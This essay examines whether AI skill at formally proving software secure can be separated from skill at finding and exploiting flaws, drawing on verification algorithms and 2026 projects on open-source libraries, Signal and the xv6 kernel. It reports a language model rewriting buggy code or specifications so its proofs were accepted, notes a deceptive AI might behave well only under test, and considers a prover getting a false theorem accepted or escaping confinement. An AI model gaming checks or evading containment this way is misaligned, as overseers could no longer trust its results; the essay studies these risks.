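# Can AI Skill at Proving Software Secure Be Separated from Skill at Breaking It?

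## What does it mean to separate verification skill from cyber offense?

Formal verification is the practice of proving, with machine-checked logic, that a program meets a precise description of what it must do. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every input within its stated scope, including those nobody thought of. For decades this was slow, rare work for specialists. AI systems now do a good deal of it, and they also find security flaws in software and write working attacks. This raises the question of whether a developer could build or offer an AI with the first ability and without the second. Much of the disagreement depends on what "without" means and, before that, on how a few terms are defined.

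### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification states precisely what a program must do or must never do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a first attempt might require that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. This is precise but wrong, because a program that throws the list away and returns three zeros satisfies it. A proof that a program meets this specification could be valid and still be worth very little. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

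A formal proof is a series of steps, written in a machine-readable language, in which each step follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects those steps. People write and check such proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Nearly all the labor goes into finding a proof rather than checking it. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years to verify, or about half a day's work per line of code. He thinks language models are well suited to finding proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof a model hallucinates and makes it try again, so people can rely on an accepted proof without trusting the model.

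A lot of the security value comes from one modest specification, memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. If a program sets aside 100 bytes for a name and copies in a 300-byte name without checking the length, the extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory. This is called a buffer overflow. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory safety bugs, though that figure probably fits large C and C++ programs better than software in general.

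One current example of such a specification comes from the proofs that Anthropic and the company Theorem published in October 2026 for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it requires the compiled program to exit normally, with no crash or memory-safety error, on inputs under 64 MB in a modeled environment of Linux and RISC-V, a processor design. The specification mostly does not cover whether the library computes the right answer.

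### From a bug to an attack

A bug is any program behavior that breaks the program's specification, which often nobody has written down. For example, a login page that lets people in without a password breaks a rule that everyone understands. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls conflicts with such implicit rules "logic bugs".

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can reach and use to gain something. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, similarly defines it as a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. A bug can exist for years before it becomes a vulnerability, as one did in FFmpeg, a video library used by many services. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this bug back to 2003. FFmpeg's decoder keeps a table of which slice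 of the frame each block of the picture belongs to, and it uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet", but a real slice can also get that number. The mistake was harmless at first because real video has only a handful of slices per frame. In 2010 a reorganization of the code made it a vulnerability, because a file with 65,536 slices in a single frame could then make the decoder write outside its own memory.

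An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. Crashing a video decoder gains an attacker little, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to do much more with the FFmpeg flaw. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system was far more useful to an attacker. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic language model they were testing, wrote an exploit for it that gave an outsider with no account full control of a server.

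Cyber offense covers the whole attack, from choosing a target to acting inside it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored actor likely ran with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some attacks, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, need no software flaw. And as the engineers' association IEEE points out, a vulnerability causes harm only if someone can reach and exploit it. So an argument that skill at proving software secure comes with skill at finding bugs covers only the beginning of an attack, and any conclusion about offense must also account for the later steps.

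### Why safety researchers care

The question comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for making AI itself safe. The paper notes that testers can miss a serious fault, and that a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well until it ends. As an alternative to testing, it proposes trusting three components rather than the AI that writes the output. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI or its output meets the specification relative to the world model.

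Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that this only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. The objection is serious if the AI is giving medical advice, but it has less force for ordinary software, where the "world" is mostly a processor and an operating system that engineers designed and documented. The 2024 proposal includes an example of this kind, in which an AI software engineer works out what old, buggy infrastructure code was meant to do and replaces it with code that provably does it.

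Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of software takes "highly specialised cognitive labour", and they hope to train an AI to do it. The agent would interact only with a theorem prover and add formal facts to a library. It would be trained on mathematics and computer science and learn little about anything else. Nobody would have to trust its proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check them. They want the agent to stay below "ASL-4", a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk. That limit would still permit a system that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, since the level just below ASL-4 includes such systems.

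Their stated worry was that the agent might seek power. Restricting the information it receives makes sense for that purpose, because a system given no information about banks or governments has little to base such a plan on. The same reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, because the agent is still given computer science, which is a large part of what it takes to find a flaw in a program.

If skill at proving real code does bring offensive skill with it, the most obvious risk is misuse, because anyone who runs or steals the prover could also use it to attack software. The scheme itself is also at risk, because the checker is software that runs on other software and regularly takes input from an AI the scheme doesn't trust. A prover that could exploit flaws might get a false theorem accepted or break out of its confinement. The checker's few hundred lines make a small target, but the software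 it runs on can also have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath a verified program.

### Four claims

People who say that verification and offense can or cannot come apart may have any of four claims in mind.

- The reduction claim: one task logically reduces to the other, so that any method for the first yields, with modest extra work, a method for the second.
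- The correlation claim: existing systems that do one well also do the other well.
- The training claim: training can produce a system that has one skill and lacks the other.
- The release claim: a developer can give people one skill and withhold the other, even when the underlying model has both.

The reduction claim and the correlation claim count against separation if they are true. The training claim and the release claim count for it.

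Settling the reduction claim requires an argument about what a failed proof reveals, in particular whether it yields an input that breaks the program. No benchmark can settle the claim. A prover has to rule out every bad input, while a bug hunter needs to find only one, so a good prover might make a good bug hunter without the reverse being true. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers properties Python code ought to have and tests them on generated inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas without producing any proofs.

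The natural evidence for the correlation claim is many models' scores on both kinds of task. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so their proof and exploit scores would rise together even if the two skills had nothing in common, and both would presumably rise with French translation scores too. The informative cases are models that are unusually good at one kind of task for their general level. A correlation among models that developers trained on everything is also weak evidence about a model that someone deliberately trained to be much better at one skill than the other.

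A single system would establish the training claim if it could prove real code safe but failed at offense even when competent people tried hard to elicit it. Those people should be allowed to do some further training on the system, since a skill that returns after a week of fine-tuning was hardly absent. The theorem-proving agent of Dalrymple and colleagues is only a proposal for such a system. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. So the usual way of training a strong general model can produce offensive skill without anyone aiming for it. Their result doesn't show whether a different training method could avoid this.

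The release claim concerns filters, refusals, access rules and interfaces, and the evidence for it is what happens when determined people try to get around them. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that an AI tool would stay a tool for long, because a user can run it in a loop, asking for the best next action each time. That concern applies more strongly to a model that answers any question than to a service that provides only finished proofs. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected industry partners and open-source developers, but this didn't test the release claim because those users still got both skills together.

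### The case on each side

The two skills are hard to separate because trying to prove code secure can expose its bugs. A proof of memory safety has to account for every place where a program touches memory and show why nothing goes wrong there, so the prover is well placed to notice when something does. Before language models took up this work, formal verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections, helped find an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that work on the 123 libraries uncovered bugs that had escaped detection for years. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the head of Claude Code had a model formalize one of Anthropic's software kits, and that a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for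 bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of concurrent steps). The paper adds that such a run does not show the code to be correct, but an attacker looking for bugs does not need that assurance.

The rest of the case is that an AI has to be a strong general programmer to verify real code, because real code is messy. Mythos Preview was a strong general programmer, and it turned out to be able to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues say that "the same improvements" made it better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

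The case for separability relies on the many steps between finding a bug and carrying out an attack. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was very good at finding bugs. Anthropic sent 112 of its bug reports to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. But when Opus 4.6 tried to turn the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A prover has even less reason to learn the later steps, because it never has to defeat a defense, pick a victim or stay hidden, and a checker doesn't reward it for being able to.

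Two things weaken this argument. The Firefox experiment compared finding bugs with exploiting them and did not test proving software secure. The gap between finding and exploiting also closed quickly, since Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Still, Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that Anthropic had tried to improve in all areas, so its results cannot show how a proving model would turn out if its developers had tried from the start to keep its skills narrow.

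## How does a failed proof turn into a bug?

Many automatic provers test a statement by searching for a counterexample, meaning concrete values that make the statement false. The proof succeeds if there are none. This is the main reason to believe the reduction claim, that a way of proving software secure is also a way of finding its flaws. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) examines what happens when the prover does find a counterexample. The proof has then failed, but the counterexample may describe a bug. Two short pieces of C code show why it doesn't always do so.

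### A copy routine with a bug

```c
void copy_in(const char *src, int n) {
    char buf[64];
    if (n > 64) return;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < (unsigned)n; i++)
        buf[i] = src[i];
}
```

This C routine copies n bytes into a 64-byte buffer and rejects any n above 64. But the length check treats n as a signed integer, so a negative n passes. The loop then converts n to an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. With 32-bit integers, the converted value U(n) is n when n is zero or more and n + 2³² when n is negative, so U(−1) is 4,294,967,295.

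The specification here is memory safety, which requires every write to buf[i] to have i between 0 and 63. To prove it, a verifier first produces a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the code meets the specification. The usual method, due to Edsger Dijkstra, works backward from the requirement. Huang and colleagues write the general form of a verification condition as P ⇒ (b wp Q), where b is the code, P is what holds before it runs, and Q is what must hold afterward. The weakest precondition, "b wp Q", is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees Q at the end.

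For a single write the recipe is easy to follow by hand. At the write, the program needs i < 64. Going back one step, the write happens only if the loop test has passed, so i < U(n), and i is at least 0 because it is unsigned. Going back further, the program enters the loop only if n ≤ 64, and nothing in the loop changes n. Put together, the verification condition is:

if n ≤ 64 and 0 ≤ i < U(n), then i < 64.

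The verifier passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can make a formula over numbers, arrays and similar data true. The solver searches for values that make the "if" part true and the "then" part false, such as n = −1 and i = 64. The "if" part is true because −1 is at most 64 and 64 is below 4,294,967,295, but the "then" part is false because 64 is not below 64.

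The solver was trying to prove the routine safe, but those two numbers amount to a bug report. They give the argument that triggers the bug (n = −1) and the position of the first write outside the buffer (64, one byte past the end). Anyone who calls the routine with n = −1 can reproduce the overflow.

If the routine requires 0 ≤ n ≤ 64, the proof succeeds, because U(n) then equals n and so i < n ≤ 64. Enforcing this requirement with a check in the code removes the bug, but a precondition, which is a promise that callers must keep, only moves it, because each caller now has to prove that the n it passes isn't negative. If a caller reads n from a network packet, which an attacker can control, the proof of that caller fails too. A prover working through a whole program can therefore trace a bad value back, caller by caller, to where it enters.

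The result also depends on how the prover models the machine. A prover that treated n as an ordinary integer in both places would accept the buggy routine, because a loop that counts from 0 up to −1 never starts.

### A failed proof without a bug

```c
char buf[64];
unsigned i = 0, j = 0;
while (i < 64) {
    buf[j] = 0;
    i++;
    j++;
}
```

This code has no bug. The two counters start at 0 and rise together, so j is at most 63 at the write. But the obvious verification condition is "if i < 64, then j < 64", and a solver immediately refutes it with i = 0, j = 64.

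The program can never reach that state, but the solver returns it anyway because of how verifiers handle loops. A loop may run any number of times, so a verifier usually can't check the passes one by one. Instead, it relies on an invariant, a statement that holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop, and discards everything else about the earlier passes. Nobody has supplied an invariant here, so nothing in the formula relates i to j.

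The missing invariant is i = j. It holds at the start because both are 0, and each pass preserves it because i = j implies i + 1 = j + 1. With it, the condition becomes "if i = j and i < 64, then j < 64", which is clearly true.

The solver reports both failures as a pair of numbers that refutes a formula, so its output alone doesn't tell them apart. They differ in whether any run of the program reaches the state those numbers describe. Producing such a run gives a failing test, while explaining why none exists gives an invariant. People who read code looking for bugs spend much of their time on the same question, such as whether the index of a write could ever be 64. This overlap is the main argument for the reduction claim.

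### Why proofs get stuck

The four common causes of a stuck proof are a real bug, a missing invariant, a wrong specification, and a prover that is too weak. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) also lists mistakes in the prover, in the solver it uses, and in the formal definition of the programming language.

A wrong specification can be hard to tell from a bug. Suppose someone specifies the repaired copy routine with i < 63 instead of i < 64. The solver returns the counterexample n = 64, i = 63, and a real run does reach that state, without harm. Running the program therefore confirms the counterexample, and someone has to know what the code was meant to do to see that the specification is at fault. Lahiri (2026) ran into this problem in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, where a language model worked with a verifier to refute buggy Python programs and also "refuted"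 six that were supposed to be correct. All six counterexamples violated the specification as written, on inputs that the documentation had never excluded. One of these inputs was a negative modulus for a function documented as returning 2ⁿ modulo p.

A weak prover fails to prove some true statements. Lahiri gives the example of (a + n)/n = a/n + 1 for any nonzero n. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, doesn't prove this unless someone writes in two intermediate steps.

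Some tools automate part of the diagnosis. Proof2Test, which Huang and Meyer introduced in *A failed proof can yield a useful test* (2022), turns the solver's counterexample into a test. In one case, a routine was meant to return the largest element of an array, but its loop stopped one element early. The prover reported only that a postcondition might be violated. The solver's internal files held a counterexample with 11,800 elements. Proof2Test shrank it to a two-element array, 0 and 1, and produced a runnable test in which the routine returns 0 instead of 1. The process took less than half a second on average across 20 programs. A small share of the generated tests passed, usually because the specification was incomplete.

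*Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) went further and used testing to identify why a proof failed. The tool it describes turns every annotation in a C program into a check that runs along with the code, then generates inputs that try to make a check fail. If one fails, the code and the specification do not match. If none does, the tool replaces loops and called functions with stand-ins that may do anything their contracts allow, and tests again. A failure that appears only with the stand-ins means that a contract, such as a loop's invariant, is too weak. In the example of the two counters, the real loop would never fail, but a stand-in could set i to 0 and j to 64 and make a check fail. If the tool covers every path with and without stand-ins and no check fails, the prover was too weak.

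Petiot and colleagues tested the tool on altered versions of 20 small C programs, each with a single mistake planted in the code or its annotations. The prover couldn't prove 848 of these versions. The tool produced a counterexample and a cause for 824 of them, and for 776 the first round of tests was enough to show that the code and specification disagreed. That rate is impressive, but the programs were at most 100 lines long and had just been broken deliberately. Huang and colleagues call a wrong implementation the most frequent cause of failure in general, but in mature code that many people have tested, a wrong invariant is presumably more common.

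### Algorithms that search for both

The link between proofs and counterexamples is older than these diagnostic tools. *Software Model Checking* (Beyer, 2023) describes automatic verifiers as tools that construct either invariants or counterexamples. Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle a suspicious state that may be unreachable.

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and three colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids the problem by limiting how long the program may run. The tool repeats the loop body a fixed number of times and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the specification within those passes. The solver's formula starts from the program's initial state and follows its actual steps, so if the model of the program is accurate, any solution is a real run. On the copy routine, a bound of 64 passes finds nothing because i only reaches 63, but a bound of 65 finds a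 negative n that breaks the specification.

The same method can prove the two-counter loop safe without an invariant. It writes out 64 passes, finds no bad write, and shows that a 65th pass can't begin. This works only because the loop is short. In *Vulnerability Detection*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) gave a bounded checker called ESBMC a harmless loop with a billion passes. The first million took 46 seconds, so the full check would take more than 12 hours at that rate. When the bound is smaller than the loop, a clean result rules out bugs only within the bound. Tihanyi and colleagues' claim that formal verification gives either a proof or a concrete counterexample holds for a bounded check that runs to completion, but not for verification in general, as the two-counter loop shows.

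Another approach is to simplify the program first. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated a loop of three steps:

1. Group the program's states into a smaller abstract model that allows everything the program can do, and possibly more.
2. Check the abstract model. If it can't go wrong, neither can the program, and the proof is done. Otherwise take the counterexample and see whether the real program can follow it. If so, report a bug.
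3. If the program can't follow it, the counterexample is spurious. Split one of the groups so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

Their small example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the abstract model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", it allows the light to stay on "go" forever, so a check that the light always turns red again fails. The real light can't do this, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the false alarm. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit storage elements), the method found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement. Two versions of the standard tool could not verify the design.

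Microsoft's SLAM brought this loop to C programs, specifically Windows device drivers. A typical rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. The retrospective *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* works through a driver that acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. SLAM's first abstract model tracks only whether the driver holds the lock, so it contains a path that skips the acquire and then performs the release, which breaks the rule. SLAM turns that path into a formula that requires x > 0 to be false at one point and true at another, with x unchanged in between. No value of x satisfies the formula, so SLAM adds "x > 0" to the facts that the model tracks, and the next round proves the driver correct.

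The refinement added exactly the missing fact, much as adding i = j did for the two counters. But refinement doesn't always find the missing fact. If the two-counter loop instead runs up to a number N known only at run time, with a buffer of N bytes, refinement can rule out j = N on the first pass, then on the second, then on the third, and so on forever, eliminating a false alarm each round without ever arriving at i = j.

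For this reason, *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) describes the tool as having three possible outcomes: verified, a validated error trace, or no useful result. The retrospective reports one of the first two more than 96% of the time on large classes of drivers. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SLAM after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. This is about as strong as evidence for the reduction claim gets, because a program built to prove drivers correct also found many bugs. The conditions were favorable, though. Engineers had written hundreds of rules, mostly about the order of calls, and had built a model of the surrounding operating system by hand. SLAM couldn't prove properties that depended on data structures in dynamically allocated memory, where many memory-safety problems arise.

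IC3 works backward from the error without writing out long runs of the program. Aaron Bradley published it in 2011 in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, which compares its strategy to that of a skilled human who looks for supporting lemmas when a statement is too hard to prove directly. IC3 keeps a series of sets of program states. The first contains the starting states, the second contains at least every state reachable within one step, the third at least every state reachable within two, and so on. The sets may also contain states that the program never reaches.

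IC3 takes a state in the last set that leads to an error and checks whether any state in the previous set can reach it in one step. If none can, IC3 removes the state and as many similar states as the same reasoning covers. If one can, IC3 repeats the check on that earlier state. A chain that gets back to a starting state is a real counterexample. When two neighboring sets become equal, that set is an invariant, and the program is safe.

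The suspicious state i = 5, j = 64 in the two-counter loop can only have come from i = 4, j = 63, which can only have come from i = 3, j = 62, and so on back to i = 0, j = 59. The program can't reach that earliest state, because it starts with j at 0 and no pass of the loop ends with i at 0, so it can't reach the suspicious state either. Ruling out enough such states in bulk yields an invariant strong enough for the proof, such as i = j.

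Sometimes no single lemma is enough. Slides also titled *Understanding IC3* include a program that repeatedly replaces both x and y with x + y. Suppose the goal is to show that y stays at least 1. Knowing only that y ≥ 1 before a step doesn't guarantee it afterward, because x might be very negative. Knowing only that x ≥ 0 doesn't guarantee that x stays nonnegative either, because y might be very negative. But if both conditions hold before a step, both hold after it. IC3 often finds such combinations, and Bradley reports in the paper *Understanding IC3* that it is among the best checkers of its type. It is well suited to systems with finitely many states, such as hardware, where it is guaranteed to finish given enough time and memory.

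*Proofs from Tests* (Beckman, Nori and colleagues, 2008) presents Dash, the algorithm that most closely ties the search for a proof to the search for a bug. Dash keeps a collection of tests it has run and an abstract model of the program, and it uses each to improve the other. If a test has hit an error, Dash reports the test. If the abstract model has no path to an error, Dash reports a proof. Otherwise it picks an abstract path to an error and follows it to the last point that some test has reached. Then it uses a theorem prover to look for an input that would go one step further. If one exists, Dash runs it as a new test. If not, Dash uses the reason none exists to split the abstract model at that point.

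On the copy routine, Dash might begin with n = 5, which safely copies five bytes. The abstract model would still contain a path to a write at i ≥ 64. To push a test along that path, Dash would eventually need an n that passes the length check and keeps the loop going past 64, and the prover would supply a negative one. On a safe program, the prover finds that no such input exists, and these results accumulate into a proof.

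Beckman and colleagues compared Dash with SLAM on 95 C programs from SLAM's own test suite. The two tools gave the same result on every program, but Dash took 17 seconds in total, while SLAM took 20 minutes. Dash also completed six device driver checks on which SLAM had timed out or stopped without an answer. Each took under a minute, and they produced four proofs and two failing tests. Like SLAM, however, Dash may run forever without producing either a proof or a failing test.

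### What no algorithm can do

Better engineering can make that third outcome rarer but can't eliminate it. Rice's theorem states, roughly, that no algorithm can decide an interesting question about behavior for every program. Memory safety is one such question. If we add a write past the end of a buffer after the last line of a program that never misuses memory, the new program commits a memory error exactly when the original finishes. So an algorithm that could always decide memory safety could also decide whether an arbitrary program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

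This rules out a method that handles every program, always stops and is always right. Much is still possible if we drop any one of these requirements. Dash handles C programs and is right when it stops, but it may not stop. Clarke and colleagues guarantee an answer for a useful class of properties, but only for finite systems. Real computers are also finite, strictly speaking, but this helps little in practice because even ten 32-bit variables have 2³²⁰ combinations of values.

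Trying every input for longer and longer will eventually expose any bug that a finite input triggers, but no procedure can eventually prove every safe program safe. If one could, running it alongside the exhaustive bug search would always determine whether a program has such a bug, and that question is undecidable. Every sound prover therefore fails on some programs that have no bug, so a failed proof cannot by itself be evidence of a bug in the way that a failed test is.

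### How far the reduction claim holds

A method that always returned a proof or a true counterexample would be a bug finder by definition. It would still be one if it returned only "safe" or "not safe", because repeated questions would reveal the counterexample. Someone could ask whether the copy routine is safe for all negative n, then for half of the negative range, and keep halving. With 2³² possible values of n, 32 questions are enough to find an unsafe one. For an input file of a thousand bytes, it takes 8,000 questions, one for each bit, which a computer can easily get through if each answer comes quickly.

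Real provers often return neither a proof nor a counterexample. Lahiri tested this on 206 short Python programs, half of them buggy, using Dafny and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The system reached a verdict on 128 programs, 118 of them correctly, and reached none on the other 78. It proved 72 of the 103 correct programs but refuted only 47 of the 103 buggy ones. A failed proof wasn't enough to refute a program because, as Lahiri writes, "an unproved goal is evidence about the proof search, not about the program." The model had to search separately for a bad input, and Dafny had to confirm that the program violated its specification on that input. Switching to a bounded model checker, which didn't attempt a general proof, raised the number of refuted programs to 65. The study didn't let the system run the programs, but an attacker with a copy of the software usually can,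 which makes a suspected counterexample much easier to confirm.

The gap between a failed proof and a bug is wider in proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, where a stuck proof usually leaves an unproved statement and no values that show it to be false. Whoever is doing the proof has to work out what went wrong. If the cause is a bug, the program can't be proved correct as it stands, so an honest prover has to find the bug or stay stuck. Skill at verification is therefore connected to skill at finding bugs, even when the tool returns no counterexample.

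A prover can also avoid dealing with a bug by changing the program or the specification. When Lahiri let the model work with Dafny without fixing either in advance, it produced accepted proofs for 98% of the correct programs and also for 98% of the buggy ones. In most of the bad proofs it had rewritten the code, and in most of the rest it had changed the specification. So the reduction claim holds in a limited form. Proving a fixed program against a fixed specification forces the prover to deal with every bug that violates the specification, but no others. The prover often has to locate the bug, but it won't necessarily produce a usable counterexample. Bug hunters can work without attempting a correctness proof, using methods such as fuzzing or incorrectness logic, a logic for proving that bugs are present.

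## What happened when AI systems proved real code safe?

Lahiri's test used short Python programs. In the autumn of 2026, several groups published machine-checked proofs about much larger software, including widely used open-source libraries, an encrypted messenger and an operating-system kernel. Some of the groups also reported bugs they found during the work.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

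Anthropic and Theorem built their proofs for 123 libraries on tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and each project supplies a small program, called a fuzz harness, that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. For a compression library, a simplified harness might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
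    buffer packed   = compress(data, size);
    buffer unpacked = decompress(packed.bytes, packed.size);
    assert(unpacked.size == size);
    assert(memcmp(unpacked.bytes, data, size) == 0);
    return 0;
}
```

At a million inputs per second, a fuzzer would need more than 580,000 years to try every input that is eight bytes long.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned such a harness into a theorem. The project first compiled the harness and the library into a single RISC-V program with two sets of extra checks. One set, AddressSanitizer, makes the program crash when it accesses memory it shouldn't, which might otherwise silently corrupt data. The other, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, does the same for operations that the C standard leaves undefined. With both in place, a program that never crashes also passes its memory checks.

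The pipeline then combined the compiled program with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. The resulting theorem reads roughly as follows:

for every input x under 64 MB, every memory layout and every response of the modeled operating system, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

Nobody writes any of this by hand. In the compression example, a normal exit requires both assertions to hold, so a proof of the theorem also shows that decompression restores the original data. Many of the real harnesses contain similar checks, so some of the proofs show more than the absence of crashes.

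A Claude agent wrote each proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proof steps, accepted or rejected it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is about 33 lines per instruction. People still have to check the harness, the theorem and the models of the processor and operating system, because the proof does not check that these are correct.

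The 239 harnesses would have been far from feasible at the old rate of half a day's work per line of code. But Lim and colleagues still list reducing the computation used to generate proofs, measured in the tokens a model reads and writes, among the improvements needed to make verification as routine as fuzzing.

### From a stuck proof to a patch

An invented example shows how this work uncovers bugs. Suppose a library reserves 256 bytes of working memory for each byte of input and stores the total in a 32-bit number, which can hold at most 4,294,967,295. For an input of 16,777,216 bytes, the total is one too large and wraps around to 0. The library then reserves no memory but writes data as if it had.

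A fuzzer is unlikely to find this bug, because fuzzers mostly use small inputs, which run faster. A prover will run into it, because proving that the writes stay inside the reserved memory requires showing that 256 × n is less than 2³² for every input length n the theorem covers. This is false from n = 16,777,216 upward, and the theorem covers lengths up to 64 MB. As with the copy routine, the failed condition points to an input that triggers the bug.

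When Claude found a bug in the real project, it patched the library. The pipeline then generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tried to prove it. This procedure has a loophole, because a library that returns immediately on every input never crashes. Lahiri's model had similarly rewritten buggy programs to get its proofs accepted. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for an audit. In the invented example, Claude could add a length check and prove that the library handles every input below 16,777,216 bytes exactly as before.

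The project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that took an input of about 20 MB to trigger. OpenNET also mentions logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files. The overflow now has an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic and Theorem also compared proofs with random testing by planting seven bugs. Random testing missed five, and the proofs missed none. The proofs could miss a planted bug only if it lay outside what the theorem covers, so their result is less surprising than it looks. The five misses by random testing are more informative, though seven bugs is a small sample.

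Someone who wanted only the bugs could follow almost the same procedure, stopping before the patch, once Claude had worked out why a proof was stuck. The proofs of which inputs a patch affects would even help an attacker, because they identify the inputs worth sending to an unpatched copy. The result is still a bug report rather than a working attack, and it covers only the calls that the harness makes.

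### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind announced a similar project on November 10, 2026. Its system, AlphaProof Code, uses agents built on the company's Gemini models to write proofs in Lean. The first target was the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol. As in the Anthropic project, the proofs concern compiled machine code, where a programming mistake can make a sound design insecure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

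*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at more than three million lines, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million. The higher figure may include Lean code other than the proofs.

Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that this took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. If that share refers to the six million lines of Lean code, people still had to review about 60,000 lines. Signal's staff commented on the method.

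The evidence on bugs comes from a test in which DeepMind took an isolated copy of the code and restored two flaws that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is in effect a bug report that a checker has confirmed, unlike a proof attempt that gets stuck.

The Signal result is weaker evidence about finding unknown flaws, because it involved only two flaws and Signal's code is public, so Gemini might have seen the fixes in training. Still, AlphaProof Code could disprove that code was safe as well as prove it, and an attacker would want the ability to disprove it.

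### A whole operating-system kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Unlike the libraries and the Signal harness, which process an input and stop, a kernel runs for as long as the machine does and must handle several processor cores, interrupts and a disk, all acting at once. Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic and Theorem study, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

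The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions, less than half the size of the typical library program above. Its proof is much longer, though, at about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or more than 180 lines per instruction. Concurrency probably explains much of the difference. The machine model has eight cores whose individual memory reads and writes can interleave in any order, and the power can fail at any moment.

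The main theorem is about what a user sees on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. This guarantee depends on nearly everything beneath the console. The kernel has to set up memory correctly, switch between programs, load the echo program from disk and handle interrupts while doing all this. The theorem also covers whether files survive a restart. If a user writes a word to a file and the power goes off and on again, a search of the file must still find the word.

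The theorem restricts which outputs are allowed but doesn't require any, so a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can check for this by running xv6. The proofs also don't rule out one process learning another's secrets, which is a more serious gap for security.

People did more here than in the library project. The two researchers laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as the text of their paper. The project took 102 days, including building the framework from scratch. Even if both researchers had worked every day, that would be about 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for the proof of seL4, a kernel of similar length. The comparison is rough because the two proofs establish different things and the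 seL4 team had neither today's tools nor an earlier kernel proof to learn from.

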